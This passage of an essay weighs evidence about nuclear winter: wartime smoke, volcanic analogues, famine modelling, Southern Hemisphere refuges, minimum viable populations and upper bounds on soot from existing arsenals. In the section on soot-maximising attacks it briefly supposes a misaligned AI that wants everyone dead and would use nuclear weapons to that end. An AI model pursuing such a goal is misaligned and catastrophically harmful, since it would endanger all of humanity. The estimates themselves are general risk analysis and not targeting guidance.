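Robock and Zambri scaled down the results of the simulated 5 Tg war and expected smoke from the Second World War to have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2 °C. They could not check this against ocean temperatures, because the way sailors measured them changed. During the war, sailors took buckets of seawater indoors to measure the temperature, since a light on deck might attract an attack, and the water warmed up before they measured it. Soon after the war, many ships began measuring water at their engine intakes instead.

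Land temperatures in 1945 were about 0.1 °C below the average for 1940 to 1944, and about 0.2 °C below it in the Northern Hemisphere. The amount of cooling fits the prediction, but the cooling began at the start of the year, before the smoke could have reached the stratosphere. Robock and Zambri concluded that they could not detect an effect of the smoke.

Neither this null result nor the slight cooling that did occur is strong evidence about nuclear winter, because the expected cooling was no larger than the normal variation between years. In 24 climate models run without wartime smoke, the standard deviation of annual global land temperature was about 0.12 °C. By the usual test, a year has to be roughly 0.24 °C colder than expected to stand out. Even if the smoke had cooled the land by 0.15 °C, 1945 would have had only about a one in four chance of passing that test.

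Measurements of sunlight are somewhat more informative. The Smithsonian Institution's mountain observatories in Chile and California recorded their lowest wartime readings in 1944 and 1945. Robock and Zambri calculated that the dip was equivalent to a global loss of about 0.5 watts per square metre, whereas 0.5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere should have caused a loss of about 1 watt per square metre. They acknowledged that, if the observations were right, their soot estimate was probably too high.

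This admission from a leading advocate of the theory is notable because the formula behind the estimate is close to the one for nuclear war. But it doesn't show which term in the formula was wrong. The measurements came from only two sites, and the instruments also picked up ordinary pollution. Much of the dip in sunlight in 1944 came before the large raids on Japan, so factory smoke probably explains part of it. Robock and Zambri think factories are a less likely explanation for 1945, when industrial production collapsed but sunlight was even weaker than in 1944.

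### Why volcanic clouds differ from soot

We can use volcanic eruptions to test the later steps, from weaker sunlight to colder weather, failed harvests and human survival. A large eruption puts sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, usually called sulphate. Like soot, the droplets spread around the world and reduce the sunlight reaching the ground.

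The sulphate droplets in a volcanic cloud scatter nearly all the sunlight they intercept, some of it back into space, whereas soot absorbs most of the sunlight it intercepts. In Kuwait, smoke from burning pools of oil scattered only about 35 percent of the light it intercepted and absorbed the rest. The sunlight that soot absorbs heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher. A volcanic cloud mostly does not rise in this way because it absorbs much less sunlight.

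The extra height also makes soot last longer. The National Academies reports model estimates of two or three years to about eight for 5 Tg of soot to fall to 37 percent of its initial mass, whereas a typical volcanic cloud takes about a year. Sulphate behaves so differently from soot that we cannot use volcanoes to choose between these estimates.

Soot also blocks more light per tonne than volcanic droplets do. In the simulations that the National Academies compared, for amounts up to about 5 Tg, each teragram of soot reduced sunlight at the surface by about 2.7 watts per square metre. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo produced perhaps 20 to 30 Tg of droplets, which at their peak effect reduced the energy reaching the climate system by roughly 3 or 4 watts per square metre. A little over 1 Tg of soot might dim the surface by a similar amount.

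### Pinatubo, Tambora and Toba

Soon after Pinatubo erupted, a team at NASA's Goddard Institute used a climate model to predict that the world would cool by about 0.5 °C, and in 1992 it did. Robock later used a newer version of the same model to simulate nuclear war. The successful forecast is good evidence that such models can be used to estimate roughly how much the world will cool after a known loss of sunlight.

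It is weaker evidence about much larger losses. The 150 Tg war would cool the world about eighteen times as much, enough to spread snow and sea ice over large areas, which would reflect more sunlight and add to the cold. The cooling would also last much longer, so the oceans would lose more heat. Modern observations include no cooling nearly as large or as long.

*Did bombing during second world war cool global temperatures?* (Robock, 2018) uses the 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, as an analogue for nuclear winter, because crop failures and food shortages followed across the Northern Hemisphere the next year. Global cooling was probably only about half a degree, but a small drop in the average can include summer frosts in particular farming regions, and those frosts cause most of the damage. The simulated 5 Tg war cools the world by more than twice as much and for several times as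 long. Tambora makes it credible that such a war would cause hunger in distant countries, but the eruption came nowhere near threatening the human species.

A much larger eruption, at Toba on Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, is a better test of survival. In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that it had reduced humanity to a few thousand people. This would fit genetic evidence that our ancestors were once few, but later excavations have made the idea less likely. Archaeologists at Pinnacle Point in South Africa found microscopic glass from Toba in layers that show people living there before and after the eruption, with no sign of a collapse. In southern India, much closer to the volcano, similar stone tools lie above and below the ash.

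Our own survival is biased evidence, because nobody would be here to study Toba if it had killed everyone. The survival of other human species doesn't have this bias, because our existence did not depend on it. Neanderthals lived on in Europe and western Asia for more than 30,000 years after the eruption, and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* survived on the Indonesian island of Flores, less than 3,000 kilometres from the volcano.

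Toba is hard to use as evidence because nobody knows how cold it became. Simulations range from about 3 °C of global cooling to more than 10 °C, mainly because estimates of the sulphur differ so much. If the highest figures are right, small groups of foragers survived a winter as cold as the one in the 150 Tg war, though probably a shorter one. If the lowest are right, the cooling was much milder, and their survival is weaker evidence that people could survive a nuclear winter. The survivors also knew how to live off wild plants and animals, which few people do now, but humans today are far more numerous and live in many more places.

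The table shows whether each event supports the severe or the mild view of nuclear winter. "Severe" means the Rutgers and Colorado estimates, and "mild" means less soot in the stratosphere or a shorter winter than in those estimates.

| Event | Step it tests | Side it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1991 | How high smoke rises | Mild | Weakly for firestorms, more strongly for scattered fires |
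| Kuwait, 1991 | Soot made per tonne of oil | Mild | Moderately for oil, weakly for whole cities |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Cooling under thick smoke | Neither; both accept it | Strongly |
| British Columbia and Australia | Self-lofting of smoke that is already high | Severe | Strongly up to 23–35 km, weakly above that |
| British Columbia, 2017 | How long smoke lasts | Mild | Weakly, because most of the smoke was not soot |
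| Hamburg and Hiroshima | Whether a city can burn almost completely | Severe | Strongly for cities of the 1940s, less so for concrete ones |
| City fires, temperatures in 1945 | Cooling from city smoke | Neither | Hardly at all |
| City fires, sunlight in 1944–45 | Soot reaching the stratosphere | Mild | Weakly |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Cooling from a known loss of sunlight | Neither; both rely on such models | Strongly for small losses, weakly for very large ones |
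| Tambora, 1815 | Crop failure after slight cooling | Severe, on famine | Moderately |
| Toba, about 74,000 years ago | Human survival of a volcanic winter | Survival | Moderately, because the cooling is so uncertain |

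## Who would survive the worst modelled winter?

Some foragers lived through the Toba eruption, but nearly everyone alive today depends on farms. In the worst modelled winter, with 150 Tg of soot, most countries could grow almost no food. The most detailed study of the resulting famine estimates that four out of five people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year, which would leave more than a billion people with food.

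### From weather to harvests

Lili Xia of Rutgers University led the study, which appeared in *Nature Food* in 2022 with Robock and Toon among her co-authors. They took temperature, rain, humidity and sunlight from climate simulations for six amounts of soot and put them into a crop model. The model covers maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and the grass that livestock graze. A separate model of fish stocks and fishing fleets used the simulated sea temperatures and plankton growth.

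With 150 Tg of soot, the harvest of the four crops falls by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. With 5 Tg, it falls by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. The fish catch falls less because the sea cools more slowly than the land. But wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so even a much larger catch could not replace the lost grain.

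To get from harvests to the number of people without food, Xia's team assumed that:

- International trade in food stops, so each country has only what it produces.
- People eat all the stored food in the first year.
- Farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places, and crops outside the model do as badly as the four in it.
- People eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock, and animals get the other half.
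- Each country gives as many people as possible enough to live on (1,911 kilocalories a day on average) and gives the rest nothing.

The results use the population of 2010, which was 6.7 billion in the countries studied.

| Soot | Weapons | Direct deaths | Change in world food supply, year 2 | People without food, end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million | 4% |
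| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.34 billion | 80% |

After the smallest war, the world has more food for people than before, because the grain no longer fed to livestock exceeds the lost harvest. The 255 million people without food lack it mainly because trade has stopped. Even without a war, a halt in trade would leave about 5 percent of people without enough to eat if nobody changed their diet.

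With up to 47 Tg of soot, the world could in principle feed everyone if people ate all the livestock grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally between countries. At 150 Tg, the remaining food would average about 530 kilocalories per person per day, so sharing it equally would starve everyone. If it went only to as many people as it could keep alive, it would support about 28 percent of the world's population with perfect trade and 20 percent without trade.

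Twenty percent of the 2010 population is about 1.36 billion people. Xia's team did not subtract the 360 million direct deaths, but this probably makes little difference, because most of those people lived in countries where almost everyone would starve anyway.

### Which countries would have food

With 150 Tg of soot, the food supply falls by about 99 percent or more in China, France, North Korea, Russia and the United States. It falls by 94 percent in the United Kingdom, 84 percent in Pakistan, 76 percent in Israel and 65 percent in India. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population survives the second year.

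Xia's team says that Australia would be an exception, with enough food for its people, and that New Zealand would also suffer less than other countries. Smaller wars leave more exceptions. With 27 Tg of soot, for example, France, India and Pakistan would all have at least as much food as before the war.

Some of the survivors would live outside remote islands. India's remaining 35 percent of its food supply could feed roughly 400 million people at 2010 levels. However, the food model ignores war damage, and 200 weapons hit India in the original 150 Tg scenario.

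The estimate leaves out much that could make the famine worse. The crop model does not include killing frosts, stronger ultraviolet light or the loss of pollinating insects, and Xia's team did not allow for shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The count also stops after two years, although harvests are lowest in the third and fourth. The team ran only one climate simulation for each amount of soot above 5 Tg and used a single crop model throughout.

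However, the team left out almost everything people might do to produce more food. The figure of 5 billion deaths therefore applies only if farmers and governments adapt very little over two years.

### Growing food in the cold and dark

David Denkenberger directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe of this kind. In their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, he and Joshua Pearce argue that a dark, cold world would still have many sources of calories that people now use little or not at all.

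The simplest change would be to plant potatoes, barley and sugar beet nearer the equator, where the winter would be mildest. These crops tolerate cold better than rice and maize. Plastic greenhouses would keep some crops a few degrees warmer. Seaweed grows quickly on ropes in cool water and needs no farmland. Factories could also make food with little or no sunlight. Paper mills and breweries could use enzymes to turn wood and straw into sugar, and bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen could provide protein.

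*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for a 150 Tg winter, which is useful because people can't live on sugar alone. It doesn't show how much of this food they would manage to produce. The study lists the state of industry, energy and trade after the war as significant uncertainties, and notes that even the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted them substantially.

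The factory methods are the most vulnerable to social breakdown. A paper mill needs electricity, chemicals, spare parts and skilled workers, and many of the world's mills are in countries the war would hit hardest. Moving crops takes less machinery, but the seed for cold-tolerant plants is mostly in colder countries. Someone would have to ship it thousands of kilometres in the first year, before starving people ate the potatoes and barley meant for planting.

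Gardens need the least organisation. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025), a study of a medium-sized city, calculated how much land would feed one person for a year. In normal weather, peas needed the least, at 292 square metres. With only frost-resistant crops, one person would need 344 square metres, made up of 326 of sugar beet and 18 of spinach. This second figure assumes typical yields, which a nuclear winter would lower.

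Past famines give some reason to doubt that people would adapt smoothly. *Famine Foods*, a review published in October 2026, found that deaths in its historical cases depended less on the absolute shortage of food than on whether communities kept control of their own affairs, still had access to wild food and still knew how to use it. It describes famine foods as stopgaps that cannot replace farming. The comparison is imperfect because most famines occurred while food was plentiful elsewhere. In a 150 Tg winter, food would not be plentiful elsewhere, so the absolute shortage would matter far more.

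*No Place to Hide* reports similar evidence from a long cold period that began around 536. Societies did better when many people took part in politics and leaders shared authority. This suggests that adaptation would succeed in some places and fail in others, so it might save far fewer than 5 billion people but still make extinction much less likely. Feeding a million people for a year takes about 200,000 tonnes of grain, less than a ten-thousandth of a normal world harvest.

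### Australia and New Zealand as refuges

Large southern islands are far from the likely targets, the surrounding ocean limits their cooling, and both Australia and New Zealand normally export food. *No Place to Hide*, a review of 152 documents, found that Australia was resilient to the widest range of global catastrophes, though nowhere was resilient to all of them. This finding is based partly on how often researchers had mentioned each country, and the paper warns against treating it as a ranking.

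Australia's good result in the famine study depends on wheat, which would provide almost half of its people's calories once trade stopped. In the model, cooler weather raises Australian wheat yields or lowers them only slightly. This is plausible for a hot country, but it covers one crop in one model that leaves out killing frosts. Australia is also an American ally and hosts military facilities that might be targets.

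New Zealand is smaller and cooler than Australia, and less likely to be attacked. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which crops could feed it if all trade ended, including with Australia. The paper leaves out food waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because these stocks would help only for a while.

A rough calculation suggests that New Zealand has ample land to feed its people. A diet of sugar beet and spinach takes 344 square metres per person, so 5.3 million people would need about 1,800 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of the country. If the cold cut yields by four-fifths, they would need 9,100 square kilometres, or about 3.4 percent. They would also need enough seed, and much more labour than they now put into farming.

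Both countries would lack many things they now import. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so it depends on foreign petrol and diesel to run its tractors and trucks. Neither country makes all the medicines, fertiliser, electronics and machine parts it uses. *No Place to Hide* describes continued trade as essential even for Australia. It mentions local biofuel as a partial substitute for imported fuel, because refineries that process food oils could make biodiesel.

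These shortages could kill many people and end modern life on the islands, but they are unlikely to kill everyone. People farmed in both countries before they had tractors. If nine out of ten New Zealanders died, about half a million would remain. Xia's team expects refugees from Asia and elsewhere, who would also need food. But without fuel, ships would struggle to bring very large numbers across thousands of kilometres of ocean.

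### The smallest population that could persist

A very small population can die out even if it has enough food. Close relatives have children together, harmful genes become more common, and one epidemic or storm can kill everyone. Biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest number likely to avoid extinction.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, for the smallest group that could repopulate. In an interview with her, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) discuss a figure as low as 300. Rodriguez gives the example of the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

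That example shows that a population can survive severe inbreeding, but not that 350 people could survive alone, because the founders lived among much larger populations and traded with them. One reader commented that the range of 100 to 1,000 seems to cover only genetic problems, whereas biologists normally include the risk from natural disasters too. Rodriguez allows for disasters separately. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without counting damage to the climate.

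In the modelled 150 Tg winter, 1.36 billion people have food, which is 17,000 times the higher of these numbers, 80,000. New Zealand's population alone is 66 times 80,000. The survivors would be too few only if the famine estimate were wrong by a factor of thousands, and in every region at once.

### Rodriguez's argument that collapse would not kill everyone

Rodriguez considers catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people. Her second case includes a nuclear winter and leaves 800 million people alive. She thinks it very unlikely that they would all die within a generation, which another reader interprets as a 1 to 10 percent chance. In her third case, biological weapons add to the deaths and 800,000 people survive. She considers extinction fairly unlikely even then.

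She gives several reasons. Between 1 and 2 billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves, and she expects at least a tenth of them to still have the land and tools to continue. Leftover food, fuel, medicine and tools would give others time to learn how to farm. The cold would be much milder in some regions than in others, and survivors would live in scattered groups, so no single drought or epidemic could reach them all.

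If survivors are split into *n* groups, and each has an independent probability *q* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *q*ⁿ. If 8 million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With only 80 such groups, it would be 45 percent.

The weakest step is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges that if this is wrong, she has underestimated the risk. After a nuclear war, every group would face the same dark sky for years. If there is a probability *c* that conditions are bad enough to kill every group, the total chance of extinction becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ. If *c* is 5 percent, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent no matter how many groups there are. The value of *c* has to come from evidence about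 the mildest places, such as the harvest models for Australia.

Her argument about leftover supplies is also weaker than it looks. She assumes that 90 percent of people die at the start, leaving the stored food to the other 10 percent. A commenter estimates that if the war came just before the northern harvest, the world would have about three months' food. That would last a tenth of the population two and a half years, or a little over one year if, as she assumes, the war destroyed 55 percent of the food. In the 150 Tg scenario, however, the explosions kill only about 5 percent of people. Most of the others would eat from the stores before they starved, leaving little for the survivors.

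This objection weakens her conclusion less than it seems to. Xia's team assumed that all stored food was gone after the first year and still found that the second year's food could support more than a billion people. Leftover supplies would matter most to people in regions where farming had stopped.

Survivors might also lack the knowledge to live in a colder climate. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 explorers died in the Arctic while the local Inuit, who knew how to hunt there, lived well. She replies that modern survivors would have books and tools. But a tropical farmer whose land became 5 to 10 °C colder would also face an unfamiliar environment, with seed unsuited to it. The best-placed people might be highland farmers in the Andes or Ethiopia, who already grow potatoes or barley in the cold and live close to warmer land.

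She says she spent two or three hours on whether farming could continue in a nuclear winter, and about one hour on whether small groups would find one another. Her probabilities are therefore best read as informed guesses. Some readers with relevant knowledge thought them too high. One pointed out that in 1750, with much less productive crops, the world fed as many people as survive in her second case. Another did not expect extinction but thought its probability was "non-negligible".

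Rodriguez also considers whether survivors might kill one another. She expects violence over food to subside once the remaining food is enough for the people left, and she doubts that conventional fighting could kill 800 million people in scattered places. Critics reply that people also fight for revenge or out of fear. Such fighting could greatly raise the death toll, but it would not be a deliberate effort to find and kill every survivor.

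### The case for extinction

The idea that a nuclear winter could end the species is as old as the theory. Sagan (1983) noted that some policymakers dismissed such claims as alarmist, although respected scientists had given similar warnings, including many of the American and Soviet physicists who built the weapons. *Global Risk*, a later account from the Federation of American Scientists, says Sagan was concerned mainly because extinction would also prevent every future generation from living. This argument is about how bad extinction would be, and it applies even if extinction is unlikely.

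Steven Starr of the University of Missouri makes a more direct case in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*. He predicts that most humans and large animals would starve in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. His argument has four main premises:

1. A war with American and Russian long-range weapons puts up to 180 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, where it stays for ten years or more.
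2. The smoke blocks up to 70 percent of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35 percent in the Southern.
3. The cold prevents crops from growing for many years, probably a decade or longer.
4. The few survivors face a radioactive and toxic environment, in which they might not be able to live.

The first two premises come from the Rutgers and Colorado research and depend on the disputed soot estimates. The third goes beyond that research. Starr's evidence for it is freezing temperatures in the farming regions of North America and Eurasia, but he applies it to the whole world. By his account, daily frosts there would last only one to three years. The Southern Hemisphere would keep 65 percent of its sunlight by his figure, and in the famine study Australia can still grow wheat.

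Starr needs the fourth premise to get from mass death to extinction, but he poses it as a question instead of defending it. The fallout estimates from the 1980s give him little support, because they put average doses in the Southern Hemisphere well below natural radiation. Poisons from burning cities would be worst near those cities. The comparison with the dinosaurs is also misleading, since the asteroid produced about a hundred times as much soot as the war would.

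Starr's conclusion that most people would die matches the famine study's result for 150 Tg of soot. He concedes that extinction is "debatable" but sees no need to settle the question. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review that cites both severe and mild soot estimates, concludes that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Anyone making a stronger case for extinction would have to explain how food production could fail in Australia, New Zealand and the tropical highlands during the same few years, and why nobody there could live by fishing. Frosts that the crop model doesn't capture, ultraviolet damage and the loss of seed could each make the famine much worse, and together they might ruin farming in places where the model predicts crops would still grow. No published simulation has combined them to test whether any region could still feed a few thousand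 people.

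## Could existing arsenals cause extinction if they were aimed to make the most smoke?

States choose nuclear targets to destroy an enemy's weapons or to deter an attack by threatening its cities, not to make smoke. CamxRisk's *Nuclear Winter* (2024), an essay written for a research fellowship, uses the term "counter-climate" for a strategy of burning whatever would cool the world most. Such a strategy would starve the attacker's own people along with everyone else's. The essay calls it doubtful that this would be in anyone's interest, or that it would deter an enemy better than existing threats do.

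This would not deter an actor that wanted everyone dead, whether a person or a misaligned AI. The 150 Tg scenario describes a war between states, so it does not directly show what such an actor could do with the same weapons, but the published totals give a rough upper bound.

### An upper bound of about 400 Tg

In the 150 Tg war, the 4,400 weapons make an average of about 34,000 tonnes (0.034 Tg) of soot each. If each of the world's 12,187 warheads made that much, the total would be about 415 Tg.

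The total could be higher than this. The original estimate for the same war was 180 Tg of soot, and using it would raise the total to about 500 Tg. Many real warheads also have yields above the 100 kilotons the scenario assumes, although a larger yield adds relatively little soot.

Most of the other errors make 415 Tg too high. Crowded districts are scarce, and the 4,400-weapon war already hits many of them. In Toon and colleagues' calculation for China, the first 510 of 2,000 weapons made half the soot, which implies that total soot grows roughly with the square root of the number of weapons. If the same pattern held worldwide, the whole arsenal would make 150 × √(12,187 ÷ 4,400), or about 250 Tg. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the 4,400-weapon war leaves out most of the world's countries.

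| Warheads used | Soot if every warhead makes 0.034 Tg | Soot if returns diminish as in China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,012 (deployed) | 137 Tg | 143 Tg |
| 9,745 (military stockpiles) | 332 Tg | 223 Tg |
| 12,187 (all) | 415 Tg | 250 Tg |

Many fires would also overlap or spread into fields, because cities don't divide neatly into circles of 86.6 square kilometres, the area each would burn. Without any overlap, 12,187 fires would burn about 1.06 million square kilometres, roughly all the built-up land in the world.

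No one could fire the whole arsenal at once, either. About two-thirds of the warheads are not deployed, so people would have to take them out of storage and fit them to missiles or aircraft during a war that was destroying bases and killing crews. Some of the deployed weapons would also fail. If a fifth did, the remaining 3,200 would make 110 to 130 Tg of smoke, less than in the war that climate modellers have already simulated.

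All these figures depend on the soot formula and on the assumption that the fires carry the soot high enough to last. The 415 Tg is the soot left after early rain, so the fires would first produce about 620 Tg. If only 6 percent of that reached the stratosphere, as in the Los Alamos simulation, about 37 Tg would be there, plus any soot that sunlight lifted later.

### How much soot the asteroid made

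Vermeer argues that warheads aimed at the most fuel-dense places would still make less ash than the asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago. The best-known estimate of the asteroid's soot supports him. *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous−Paleogene boundary* (Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) simulated the effects of 15,000 Tg of soot, an amount based on a layer of soot that geologists have found around the world. The upper bound for soot from the nuclear arsenals is less than 3 percent of that.

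*Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, a summary by NCAR, the American atmospheric research centre where Bardeen worked, explains where this much soot could have come from. The asteroid impact threw vaporised rock high above the Earth. The rock condensed, heated up as it fell back, and set forests alight. In the simulation, sunlight at the surface stayed below the 1 percent needed for photosynthesis for almost two years. The land cooled by as much as 28 °C and the oceans by as much as 11 °C. At middle latitudes, temperatures stayed below freezing for three to four years.

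Other researchers think far less soot caused the extinction. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, examined compounds that burning had left in rocks from Haiti and Spain. They estimated that the impact threw up 500 to 2,600 Tg of soot from oil in the rock it hit. Wildfires may have produced another 70,000 Tg or so, but the researchers argue that wildfire smoke rarely reaches the stratosphere. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, put the threshold for a mass extinction at 1,500 Tg of soot thrown up, with about 350 Tg staying in the stratosphere.

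That is below the 415 Tg bound. If Kaiho and Oshima are right, the asteroid comparison gives little reassurance about the largest conceivable attack, although the 250 Tg estimate would still be below their threshold.

Their low estimate conflicts with the findings of Hu, Tabor and Bardeen (2025), who simulated where the soot would have landed and compared the results with the geological record in *Soot Emission Uncertainties at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary (KPB)*. They concluded that only large fires could account for all the soot in the rocks. Their best estimate was 72,400 Tg, about 27 percent of it fine enough to stay aloft for long. This supports the larger figures somewhat, but even their best-fitting simulation explained only about 15 percent of the variation in total soot between sites.

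More important for nuclear winter, Hu and his co-authors found that 2,500 Tg of fine soot alone would have affected the climate almost as much as the far larger amount from fires. Much of the asteroid's soot may therefore have had little effect on the climate.

### Dust and sulphur

The asteroid also threw up pulverised rock and sulphur, and researchers disagree about whether soot, rock dust or sulphur caused most of the extinctions. In *Causes and climatic consequences of the impact winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, Tabor and colleagues (2020) found that each could cause severe cooling, but only soot could make the surface too dark for photosynthesis.

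In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023) measured dust grains from a site in North Dakota and concluded instead that fine dust sustained the impact winter. The dust may have stayed in the air for up to 15 years and cooled the surface by up to 15 °C, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise*. One of the researchers, quoted by AFP (2023), said it also shut down photosynthesis for at least a year. Sean Gulick, a geophysicist who was not involved, told AFP that the study did not settle what drove the winter.

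Junium, Zerkle and colleagues, in *Massive perturbations to atmospheric sulfur in the aftermath of the Chicxulub impact*, reported chemical evidence that sulphur from the impact had reached the stratosphere, where it would cool the climate most. More recently, Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, used new rock cores from the crater to estimate the total amount of sulphur. Their estimate was a fifth of earlier ones, according to Luleå University of Technology's *Sulphur less crucial to the demise of the dinosaurs* (2025), which says this points to darkness as the main cause of the extinction.

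If dust did much of the killing, we cannot use the extinction of the dinosaurs to work out how much soot it takes to cause a mass extinction. Soot alone might cause one only in larger amounts than were present then, or a smaller amount might be enough. A nuclear war would put comparatively little rock and sulphur into the stratosphere and would not heat the whole sky.

### Why 400 Tg would not cool the world nearly three times as much

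Kaiho and Oshima ran a climate model with five different amounts of soot, two of them large enough to be useful here. The runs used today's continents and ice sheets, so they are easier to apply to a nuclear war than simulations of the Cretaceous. The table combines results from both their papers. Except for the 350 Tg figure, the stratospheric amounts assume that the same share of the soot stays in the stratosphere in every case.

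| Soot thrown up | Soot in the stratosphere | Loss of sunlight at the surface | Global cooling | Cooling on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Tg | about 5 Tg | – | 0–0.5 °C | 0–1 °C |
| 200 Tg | about 45 Tg | – | 2–3 °C | 4–5 °C |
| 500 Tg | about 120 Tg | 50–60% | 4–6 °C | 6–9 °C |
| 1,500 Tg | about 350 Tg | 80–85% | 8–10 °C | 10–16 °C |
| 2,600 Tg | about 600 Tg | 85–90% | 8–11 °C | 10–18 °C |

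Adding 250 Tg of soot to 350 Tg already in the stratosphere cools the globe by at most another degree or so. The first 350 Tg block at least 80 percent of sunlight, so even total darkness could remove only another 15 to 20 percent. The oceans also release stored heat, which slows the fall in air temperature until the soot begins to clear. Denser soot clumps faster, so it falls sooner and blocks less light per tonne.

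The asteroid simulation with 15,000 Tg of soot fits this pattern. If land and ocean had reached their greatest cooling at the same time, the planet would have cooled by about 16 °C on average, given today's proportions of land and ocean. That is less than twice the 9 °C of cooling in the 150 Tg war, from a hundred times as much soot.

Extra soot did make the cold last longer. In the 2016 paper, severe cooling on land lasted two years with 500 Tg of soot, three years with 1,500 Tg and five years with 2,600 Tg. Longer cold could matter more to survivors than a slightly lower temperature, because food stores run out.

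More smoke would also keep deepening the darkness after the cooling had levelled off. A fall from 20 percent of normal sunlight to 1 percent would barely change the temperature, but it would stop most plants from growing. Kaiho and colleagues found that enough light for photosynthesis remained on land and at the sea surface even in their largest case, with about 600 Tg in the stratosphere. CU Boulder, Toon's university, reported that 5,000 Tg would have made photosynthesis impossible for a year. The limit probably lies between these amounts, so 415 Tg should leave enough light for plants to grow in at least some places. But some regions would be much darker than average, and food crops need far more light than the minimum for photosynthesis.

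These results are a weak basis for predicting a nuclear winter caused by 400 Tg of smoke. The model of Kaiho and Oshima gives 4 to 6 °C of cooling with about 120 Tg, whereas the Rutgers and Colorado models give about 9 °C with 150 Tg. If the Rutgers and Colorado models are closer to the truth, 400 Tg could cool the world by well over 10 °C. Hardly anyone has used these models to simulate a nuclear war with more than 150 Tg, and Xia's famine estimates also stop at that amount. The CamxRisk essay notes that there is no past nuclear winter to test any of the models against. It adds that the harm grows faster than the cooling, so an uncertain estimate should worry us more than its central value alone would suggest.

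### A smaller winter could still kill everyone

The asteroid comparison doesn't show that people would survive, though it is sometimes used to argue this. The arsenals can't make as much soot as the asteroid did, but the asteroid's 15,000 Tg was probably far more than the minimum needed to cause extinction. A third as much would still have stopped photosynthesis for a year.

The simulated 150 Tg war cools the world by about 9 °C, within the 8 to 10 °C that Kaiho and Oshima associate with the extinction of the dinosaurs. By that measure, a war fought with existing weapons could cause as much cooling as that event did.

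But a mass extinction of other species is also a poor guide to what would happen to humans. Kaiho and colleagues assumed that dinosaurs needed a monthly average temperature of at least 15 °C and could not shelter underground. People already live through far colder winters because they have clothing, buildings and fuel. Cold would threaten them mainly by reducing their food supply.

The animals that survived the asteroid give some idea of what helps when plants stop growing. On land, 12 percent of the forms that Kaiho and colleagues discuss survived, compared with 90 percent of species in fresh water. They attribute the difference to diet, since the freshwater animals ate dead plant and animal matter and did not depend on new growth. Stored grain could likewise feed people while plants aren't growing. *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020) reports that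 coasts near the poles may also have been refuges, because the sea there cooled little more than in an ordinary winter and the local species were used to cold and low light.

A small group of people would need little stored food. At about 200 kilograms of grain each per year, 80,000 people would eat 80,000 tonnes in five years, roughly the cargo of one large ship. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between two population sizes, and 80,000 people is the higher of the two. The difficulty would be keeping the grain from millions of other hungry people, and having seed and usable land when the light returned. Some groups would also have fish, or farms in the mildest places.

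Extinction therefore looks unlikely even with 400 Tg of soot, but the evidence is weaker than for 150 Tg. In a crop model of the 150 Tg case, there is still enough food for more than a billion people. At 400 Tg, the argument for survival depends on small groups with stockpiles and on places where some food might still grow, and nobody has modelled how well food would grow there.

### Larger arsenals in the future

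The world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986. There would not be enough fuel for each to make 0.034 Tg of soot, or 2,400 Tg in total, because the fires would have to cover about 6 million square kilometres, six times the world's built-up land. If soot instead grows with the square root of the number of weapons, 70,300 warheads would make about 600 Tg, similar to the largest case that Kaiho and Oshima simulated.

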